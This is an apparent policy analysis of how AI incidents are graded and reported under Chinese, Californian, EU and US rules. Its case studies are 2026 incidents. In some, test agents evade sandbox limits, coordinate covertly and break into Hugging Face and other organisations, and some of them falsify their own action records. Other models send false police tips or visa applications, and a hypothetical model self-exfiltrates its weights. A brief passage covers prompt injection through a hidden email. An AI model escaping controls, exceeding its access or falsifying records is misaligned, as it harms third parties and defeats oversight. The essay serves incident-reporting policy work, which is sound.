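The most important criticism of harm-based scales is that they give a low grade to an event that reveals a dangerous loss of control. To test this, suppose the example involved no outsider and the payment service never failed. Instead, the developer's own agent copies its weights to a rented server without being told to, and engineers find and delete the copy the next day.

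This case is arguably more alarming than the original, because the developer briefly lost control of its best model, yet its grade is lower on several scales. In China it would probably be graded "general", unless officials counted the weights as important data or used the catch-all clause. In California the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer as SB 53 describes. It would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the MIT tracker would probably rate every type of harm as negligible.

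The Code of Practice and the federal guidance handle this case better. The Code counts the copying as a serious cybersecurity breach. The federal guidance classifies it as a control incident, although the company chooses the score. Both documents are voluntary, so the criticism applies most strongly to binding law.

Gomez and colleagues explain that waiting for proof of harm can fail because a developer may see a model's weights leave its servers but not what happens next, and so may never get confirmation. They argue for escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Their main precedent is the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

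The framework's designers tested it on ten real and structured incidents. A case of an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goals produced only an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin ended in "discard". Adding triggers that do not require harm therefore does not guarantee a high grade. Because the test was small and the designers ran it themselves, it can show how grading fails but not how often.

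Governments already respond to some events more strongly than the damage justifies. The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, but Hoefer suggests the official response may have greater consequences than the applications.

Defenders of harm-based scales can reply that potential harm is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. Officials can count hours offline or leaked records, but to grade the escaped agent by its potential harm, they would have to estimate what it might have done, how likely that was, and which safeguards would have stopped it. If a model is capable enough, someone can nearly always describe how it could cause a catastrophe. The developer has a reason to play down that risk, while a competitor, or an agency that wants a larger budget, has a reason to exaggerate it. If every escape received the top grade, the grades would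 not help officials decide which one to deal with first.

Experience with nuclear accidents supports this reply. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents, describes INES as technically backward compared with the physical scales used for earthquakes. INES stops at 7, but the Fukushima disaster would need a score of 10.6 to fit the study's trend line. Nuclear accidents were hard to grade even though the harm had already happened and instruments can measure radiation. Loss of control over an AI system has no unit of measurement or settled definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reviewed definitions from AI research and terminology from defence, aviation and nuclear power, and found no consensus that policymakers could put into practice.

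The reply is convincing against grades that depend on forecasts, but much less convincing against grades that depend on observable facts. Engineers can often find out whether a copy of the weights left the company or whether an agent disabled a monitor, without estimating how many people might have died. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers define in advance which events count as incidents. This would leave less room for argument afterwards.

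Tests can also give officials some evidence of a model's potential harm before an incident. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and compare the results with these lines. If an escaped model had already crossed a red line, officials could cite that result as a reason to treat the escape as severe, rather than speculate after the event.

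Rules based on facts can still require too strong a response. If an employee mistakenly put the weights on an insecure backup drive for an hour, a strict rule on weights leaving secure storage could require the same response as a theft by a foreign government. Giving each incident two grades, one for the harm done and one for the safeguards that failed, could reduce this problem. The escaped agent would score near zero for harm and high for failed safeguards, while the misplaced backup would score low on both if the other protections held. INES uses both kinds of evidence but combines them into a single rating.

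INES is meant to communicate how significant an event was, and the IAEA warns against using it to trigger emergency responses or to compare safety between countries. A scale for deciding whether to stop a running AI system is harder to apply, because someone must assign the grade within hours and on incomplete evidence. China's reporting form allows for this with a field for an initial level.

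## Did the reporting rules catch the AI incidents of 2026?

The reporting rules mostly did not catch the AI incidents of 2026. Of five prominent incidents, authorities have publicly confirmed a formal report under an AI law for only one. That incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and lawyers disagree about whether the law required the report. The public learned of the five incidents from a victim, outside researchers and the developers' announcements.

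### The five incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with one another. The agents got around both limits, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that it did not intend to release did most of this. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, two days before the main break-in.

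OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark their test, rather than to steal the answers. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The inquiry did not examine how OpenAI discovered and handled the breach, so the detection dates rely on OpenAI's own account.

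That account includes a missed warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led to the agents' activity being found by staff, who connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that it already had.

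Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own runs, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*. The company disclosed that a model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

The incident at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby, took place in May but did not become public until September. Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

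The remaining two incidents involved government websites. An Anthropic model submitted the 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after the practice form it was meant to fill in failed to load. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that police criticised the delay of roughly two months before Anthropic detected the tip and told them.

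| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Whom the developer told | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Mainly 11–12 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face, by 21 July; the AI Office, by mid-September | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| An Anthropic model enters three organisations | By late July | Days after 21 July | The AI Office had some documents by mid-October | Days after 21 July |
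| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office as of 18 September | 11 September |
| An Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | The State Department, 8 October | 9 October |
| An Anthropic model sends a false police tip | July | Late September | The police, early October | 9 October |

Stricter deadlines would have done little to shorten the longest delays in the table, because a deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic did not notice the police tip until about two months after its model sent it.

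It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts. If the law treats a company as aware once any employee is, OpenAI knew about its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. If only the staff responsible for security incidents count, it knew much later. Under that second reading, a large developer could unintentionally gain time to report if its research and security teams communicate poorly.

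### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local. Three of SB 53's four clauses are easy to rule out. The clauses on model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The agents carried out a cyberattack of the kind listed under catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below that clause's threshold.

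The clause on models that deceive their developers is harder to apply. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of its elements uncertain.

On deception, they noted that public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report supplied some of the missing evidence a month later. Agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is cheating on a test, not subverting a developer's monitoring. The state could reply that OpenAI's staff rely on the same records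 to find out what an agent has done.

The clause's exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably does not cover this one, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met.

They thought the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and this breach, with no injuries and limited financial damage, fell far short of a disaster with mass casualties. But OpenAI later weakened that argument when, in its August account, it called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". If a developer describes an event this way, officials can reasonably say that it demonstrated an increased risk.

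Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. He was clearly right about the three clauses that require harm, but his conclusion on deception rested on much less evidence than is now public. The case for reporting under the deception clause is now stronger, although the link to a catastrophe is still debatable.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that public data are not enough to confirm whether the internal model behind most of the attack was large enough for SB 53 to apply. OpenAI's description of the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it is large but includes no figure.

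The public accounts of the other four incidents do not mention injuries either, so those incidents could qualify only under the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena write that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way California does, so those states' laws would probably have led to the same result if they had been in force.

California still took action against OpenAI, but through Attorney General Rob Bonta rather than Cal OES. Bonta opened an investigation in September and, around the start of October, announced a subpoena for more details of the company's security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A developer can therefore be sued over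 an event that, in the state's view, it never had to report. But officials could start this case only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the breach public.

### Was it a serious incident under EU law?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable only on a generous reading of the AI Act, and that a slightly different incident might not be. They therefore warn against concluding that the EU's rule works better than California's.

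On a literal reading of the EU definition of a serious incident, OpenAI had nothing to report. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property, but Bastians and Herbosch explain that "property" appears to mean physical objects here, and the agents did not damage any.

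The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models avoid this result by treating serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, takes a similar approach. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, such as the theft of its weights. They note that the guidelines give self-exfiltration, where the model itself is the actor, as an example, and that the Code lists cyberattacks by a model among the systemic risks that developers must address.

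It is then fairly clear that the breach was "serious", because the agents had escaped controls meant to isolate them, hundreds took part, and some falsified their own records.

Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. Bastians and Herbosch defend the Commission's reading on the grounds that incident reports are meant to inform the AI Office of risks that only the developer can see. The EU's Court of Justice considers a rule's purpose and context as well as its wording, but a company contesting a fine could still reasonably argue that legislators listed harms and left out cyberattacks.

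If OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were involved, the Code's five-day limit required it to report by 25 July, about a week before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

Hugging Face had separate obligations as the victim. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that European data protection law applies to a breach of personal data whether the intruder is a person or a machine, so the 72-hour deadline would have applied if the agents had reached such data. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion, and in July it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data. But it could not have named OpenAI in a report before 21 July, because it did not know whose agents they were. According to HSF Kramer, the AI Act's rule is distinctive because it places the duty to report on the developer.

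### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU, even free of charge, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI's internal research model had no customers, and the company did not plan to release it.

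In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, concludes that the breach likely falls outside the reporting duty. Küsters argues that Article 2(8) exempts the activity because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased, and that the duty in Article 55 applies only to companies whose models are on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before releasing a model. According to Constantin, other lawyers also say that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

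Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable despite the exemption because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was involved. The Act's definition covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", and the Code uses the same words for a model's involvement, so Sol did not have to be the main cause. In their view, OpenAI therefore had to report everything relevant about the breach, including the internal model's role. They add that the reduced safeguards do not matter, because the Act itself requires developers to test their models against attack. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* also stresses that Sol is a released product available in Europe.

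The dates narrowly support them. OpenAI started the tests before it released Sol on 9 July, but the agents broke into Hugging Face afterwards. The exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market, and Sol was on the market by 11 July. Küsters writes of a single unreleased model and does not discuss Sol, so his argument is weak for this breach. It is much stronger for an incident in which every agent runs on an internal model.

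If OpenAI had released Sol two weeks later, the agents would have done the same damage, but Bastians and Herbosch's simplest argument would have been unavailable. They mention a possible fallback, the view of some authors that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, with enforcement waiting until launch. This would cover Sol before its release, but not a model that the developer never means to sell.

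Two other arguments could bring such a model within the Act. The first relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes and starts operating on other companies' servers is in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines real-world testing as something a company arranges outside the laboratory to gather data, so an accidental escape does not fit the definition well. The second comes from Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who argues in MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. This is a strong argument about what the law should achieve, but it does not show that the exemption's wording allows that result.

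The other argument is that internal use counts as market placement. The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident individually. Recital 97 of the Act gives this argument some support. It says that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial chatbot might be essential to a service, but a research model taking a hacking test seems much less likely to be.

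Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because a developer must decide within days whether to report, and under the Commission's approach it would learn only afterwards whether it had to. Lagodinsky thinks legislators will need to update the Act if the exemption turns out to cover escaped agents.

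Anthropic's access to three organisations raises the same issue, though there is no obvious equivalent of Sol. The exemption should not apply if the model involved was already on the market, but Anthropic could rely on Küsters's reading if it was still in development.

### Why RubyGems went unreported

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly, and Bastians and Herbosch draw a similar inference.

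If, as OpenAI maintains, its agents only performed harmless tasks and read public information, there was no cybersecurity breach to report. But Bastians and Herbosch say the agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. Even if they are right, an attempted theft might not be a "breach" under the Commission's guidelines, which do not make clear whether near misses count. OpenAI decided whether it had to report, and it held much of the evidence needed to establish what its agents had done. The AI Office could not challenge that decision until it heard about the incident four months later.

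Bastians and Herbosch mention another case, a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach.

News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported the incident on the German wiki, where its agents generated roughly 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but The Next Web wrote that it had. Both seem to rely on the same Commission statement, that incident reports are not just a "tick-box", so one of them may have attached the statement to the wrong incident. If Euractiv is right, the Hugging Face incident is the only known OpenAI incident with a confirmed report.

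Nobody yet knows what share of incidents the EU's rule catches, because the total number of incidents is unknown. KQED cautions that silence from other developers, such as Google DeepMind and Mistral, does not necessarily mean they have had no similar events.

### The AI Office's requests and the planned investigations

By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. MLex describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin.

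Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had started enforcing the rules. She did not name the companies, but said the requests to them covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October she had told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

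As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal investigations into OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

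An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. Bloomberg's sources said that, despite the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI could therefore be found at fault on risk assessment even if it fully complied with the reporting rules for the Hugging Face breach. The Commission would have to show that the Act's duties apply to a developer's internal research, so a decision could help settle whether the reporting duties do too. It might not settle what counts as a serious incident, which would leave the RubyGems case as unclear as before.

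### What Chinese rules would have required

If a Chinese laboratory had run OpenAI's test and its agents had entered a Chinese platform similar to Hugging Face, the platform would have had to grade the damage to its own network. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Similar access would probably have been only a "general" incident unless it had met one of the CAC's criteria for a higher grade, such as a loss of CNY 5 million (about $700,000).

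A Chinese laboratory in OpenAI's position could have had its own duty to report, because it would have been the operator of a compromised network. It is unclear whether a Chinese developer must report damage that its agent does on someone else's network, but OpenAI's agents also damaged OpenAI's own. They caused the outage in early July, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

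A laboratory's duty to report would then depend mainly on whether its direct economic loss passed CNY 5 million. OpenAI paused some of its training and described significant costs and delays to its research. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits just to investigate a few days of the agents' behaviour. A laboratory of OpenAI's size would almost certainly pass the threshold if officials counted the cost of a pause as direct economic loss, but it might not if they counted only repairs.

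If the laboratory had passed that figure and realised it at once, it would have had four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, so an equivalent Chinese report might have been due the same day, compared with 25 July under the EU's Code. The laboratory would also have had to include a preliminary analysis of the cause, which should have revealed that its own agents were responsible. However, its financial loss would have triggered the report, rather than its loss of control over the agents.

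A Chinese developer would probably not have had to report most of the other incidents. False visa applications and a false police tip do not cause the kinds of network damage that the CAC's criteria measure, and the content rules in the Interim Measures do not cover models in internal tests. The three organisations that Anthropic's model entered would each have graded their own losses. The operator of a registry like RubyGems would have had to report only if the flood of packages had cost it enough money or met another criterion.

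Chinese officials might also have heard about the Hugging Face breach through reports of software flaws. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and Chinese law requires suppliers of network products to report flaws they find in their own products. A supplier's report would have described the flaw and how to fix it. But it would not have had to mention that an AI agent had found the flaw first, and the supplier might not have known that.

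## Should near misses be reported, and how can companies be brought to report candidly?

Companies should have to report serious near misses, because a near miss may be the only warning officials could get before an agent does damage. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. No US law clearly required the company to tell anyone. But a duty to report does not guarantee frank reports, because the details that would help another developer avoid the same failure can also help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a reason to report as little as the law allows.

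### What GovAI recommends

Several jurisdictions already had reporting duties in 2026, but the public learned of that year's incidents in other ways. In GovAI's September brief, Zaheed Kara infers that the duties have important gaps. Six of Kara's seven recommendations concern what companies report and what happens afterwards. The other, a trial of safe harbours, aims to make the reports candid.

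Kara would make it mandatory to report near misses. Legislators could use the definition of a near miss in the federal key practices. Reporting near misses would help partly by giving officials more cases to study, since they cannot find many patterns in a handful of break-ins, and blocked or contained attempts are probably far more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents and lists several uses for incident data, including finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

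Kara would also include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would matter most in the EU, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test. SB 53 already applies to unreleased models, so the main obstacle to covering these incidents in California is the threshold of harm.

An independent investigation would be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was voluntary and did not cover how OpenAI had discovered and handled the breach. A legal requirement could let investigators choose their own questions and continue until they had answered them. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record, which a developer's own account is unlikely to provide.

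Victims also need to know whose agent broke in, and Kara asks for more reliable ways of attributing agents to their developers. Hugging Face announced its breach without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. A developer could, for example, have its network gateway attach a signed label to everything its agents send, so that a victim who found the label in its logs could look up the developer. The gateway rather than the agent should add the label, because an agent evading its controls might leave it off. Labels would not help if the agent found a route around the gateway, or if someone else were running a published model on their own computer.

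Investigators can use only the records that still exist, so the law should specify what data developers must preserve. More than 120 organisations back SAFE, a proposed reporting framework for AI agents that lists nine categories of evidence. They include prompts, step-by-step records of what an agent did, its use of other software, its permissions and any human approvals, according to *what the evidence list actually defines*, an article by TinyFish, a company that makes web agents. Prompts matter because the cause may be something the agent read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers extracted a user's sensitive information from Microsoft's Copilot by hiding instructions in an email. An investigator without the email might conclude that the agent had acted on its own initiative. Developers should also keep these records where agents cannot change them, because some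 agents in OpenAI's test falsified theirs.

After an investigation, Kara would have developers plan how to fix the failure, have someone check that they did, and spread the lessons across the industry. The check could involve rerunning the test the agents escaped from to see whether the new controls hold. EU law does not require developers to share lessons routinely. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern through a private channel, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the channel is implemented and used.

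### Sorting the reports

Wider reporting duties would bring in more reports, and officials would have to decide which to read first. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, so officials would defeat its purpose if they discarded too much information or let important cases get lost among the rest. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since moved to Cal OES, which receives the incident reports.

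Officials could sort reports by what they intend to do with them. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* for tying cyber reporting to public policy purposes. If an agent is still active on other companies' servers, someone has to warn the victims that night. If engineers have found a new way for agents to escape a test environment, other developers need to hear about it within days, but the public may not need to. Monthly totals of blocked connections can wait because they are useful mainly for spotting trends.

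### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law, but on 21 August 2026, a month after revealing its part in the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

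OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify because the agents obtained credentials and private data. The word "could" might also cover failed attempts, such as the alleged attempts to steal credentials through RubyGems. The visa applications and the false police tip would probably not qualify, because the models submitted them through public websites and are not known to have taken confidential information. A model that copied its own weights or deceived its developer would not qualify either, unless it also threatened someone else's data. OpenAI's proposal is much narrower than Kara's, though an incident would no longer have to injure someone to be reportable.

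California does not appear to have amended SB 53 by early December. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's 31 August deadline for passing bills, so any change will probably wait until 2027. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still called the law's definition of a critical safety incident narrow and wrote that no breakout had clearly met it. A change in California alone would not change the thresholds in New York and Illinois.

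### Why companies hold back

Suppose a developer reports that its research team saw agents breaking the rules in March but never told the security team. Another developer could read this and check whether its own teams talk to each other, but a lawyer suing the first developer could also use it to show that the company ignored a warning. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", and evidence of an earlier warning would help support that claim.

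Federal policy adds to the pressure. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. If lawsuits are the main penalty, companies' lawyers will want to control what engineers write down. Companies also cannot be sure what they would be admitting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports experts' doubts that US law covers rogue agents, and Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access. Lawyers who cannot tell which admissions would expose the company to liability are likely to advise against all of them. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks that efforts to collect safety data are probably at an impasse, and that companies need to integrate their legal and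 engineering departments better.

Making reports mandatory does not ensure that companies report candidly. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so a developer can comply and still leave out everything its competitors would need to know.

Kara recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. A safe harbour is a promise that authorities will not use information a company shares in good faith against it legally. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, also favours safe harbours. It adds a financial incentive for voluntary schemes, in which a developer would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments for as long as it took part in good faith. A developer that withheld reports would therefore lose money, a penalty that a safe harbour alone does not impose.

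Others want to keep companies fully liable. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, criticises senators for proposing to limit technology firms' liability and states' enforcement powers. The criticism is convincing against broad immunity, because a company that could cancel its liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent incidents. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. The developer would still be liable for carelessness, but reporting the incident would not make its position worse. The report would have to stay confidential, though, because plaintiffs could otherwise use it to find the other evidence.

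The White House is moving towards safe harbours for cybersecurity information, even as it relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to let infrastructure operators disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), but it adopted no rule. Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that on 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and encourage voluntary sharing. Agencies have 12 months for this work and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (2026). Companies would still have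 to fix the flaws they report.

A federal agency can promise that it won't punish a company, but a White House memo cannot block a lawsuit by California or a private plaintiff. Congress could block such lawsuits. Its Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain data about cyber threats, but is due to expire on 11 December. Even if Congress renews it, the act may not protect a developer's explanation of why its own agent misbehaved, because it covers signs of an attack and defensive measures.

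### What aviation does differently

Pilots in the US can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to its database and returns a slip to the pilot as proof of filing. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the slip can spare the pilot a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

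The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates accidents. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can gather their own evidence. A similar board for AI could carry out the independent investigations that Kara wants and give developers some of the protection of a safe harbour.

TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* attributes the success of aviation reporting to NASA's independence, the penalty waiver and the removal of identities. Removing identities would be harder in AI because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report about 1,200 agents that escaped from a hacking test would identify OpenAI to everyone in the industry, even without its name. Competitors might also learn from a report how the developer trains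 and tests its models, so the developer would have a commercial reason to be vague as well as a legal one.

The waiver would not work well for AI developers either. A pilot mainly wants to keep a licence, and the FAA can promise that. A large developer has more to fear from lawsuits, investors and customers than from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. Because the waiver excludes accidents and crimes, the same rule for AI might protect a developer that reported a contained escape but not one whose agents had broken into another company.

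Separating the agency that collects reports from the one that punishes companies would be easier to copy, but neither California nor the EU has fully done so. In California, Cal OES receives the reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, may also share them with other agencies. In the EU, developers report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission can fine them. SAFE has no independent holder of the data, no immunity and no safe harbour, and TinyFish expects companies to respond rationally to the lack of these protections.

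### Objections to wider reporting

Officials could receive more reports than they can read, because AI agents make small mistakes all the time. One agent bought eggs when its user had asked it only to check prices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. A supporter of a federal database quoted in that article suggests mandatory reports for grave events, such as deaths and disruptions of critical infrastructure, and voluntary reports for near misses. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. But if reporting near misses were voluntary, OpenAI could still have kept quiet about what its team saw in May. A compromise would be to require a report whenever an agent gets past at least one safeguard, and to accept periodic totals for attempts that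 the first safeguard stops.

A detailed report could also help attackers. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and criminals could have used a description of those flaws before the suppliers fixed them. SAFE's timetable addresses this by keeping the first report confidential. According to TinyFish, that report is due within four business days, followed by public preliminary findings within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90 days. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Still, every extra copy of a report increases the risk of a leak, so a developer can fairly object to having to describe the same breach to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office. A single secure channel would reduce both that risk and the cost of reporting.

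Cost matters most to smaller firms, because lawyers, log storage and outside investigators take up a larger share of their budgets. State laws avoid much of this problem by covering only companies that train very large models, but serious incidents can also start outside those companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Outside researchers could do some of this reporting without burdening small firms, though they would not have access to the firms' internal logs.

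SB 53 and Article 55 require reports to authorities but not to victims, so the organisations harmed may not be told. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. The federal key practices advise companies to work with those affected, but Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. SAFE would have the developer notify the affected organisation immediately and exposed customers within 72 hours.

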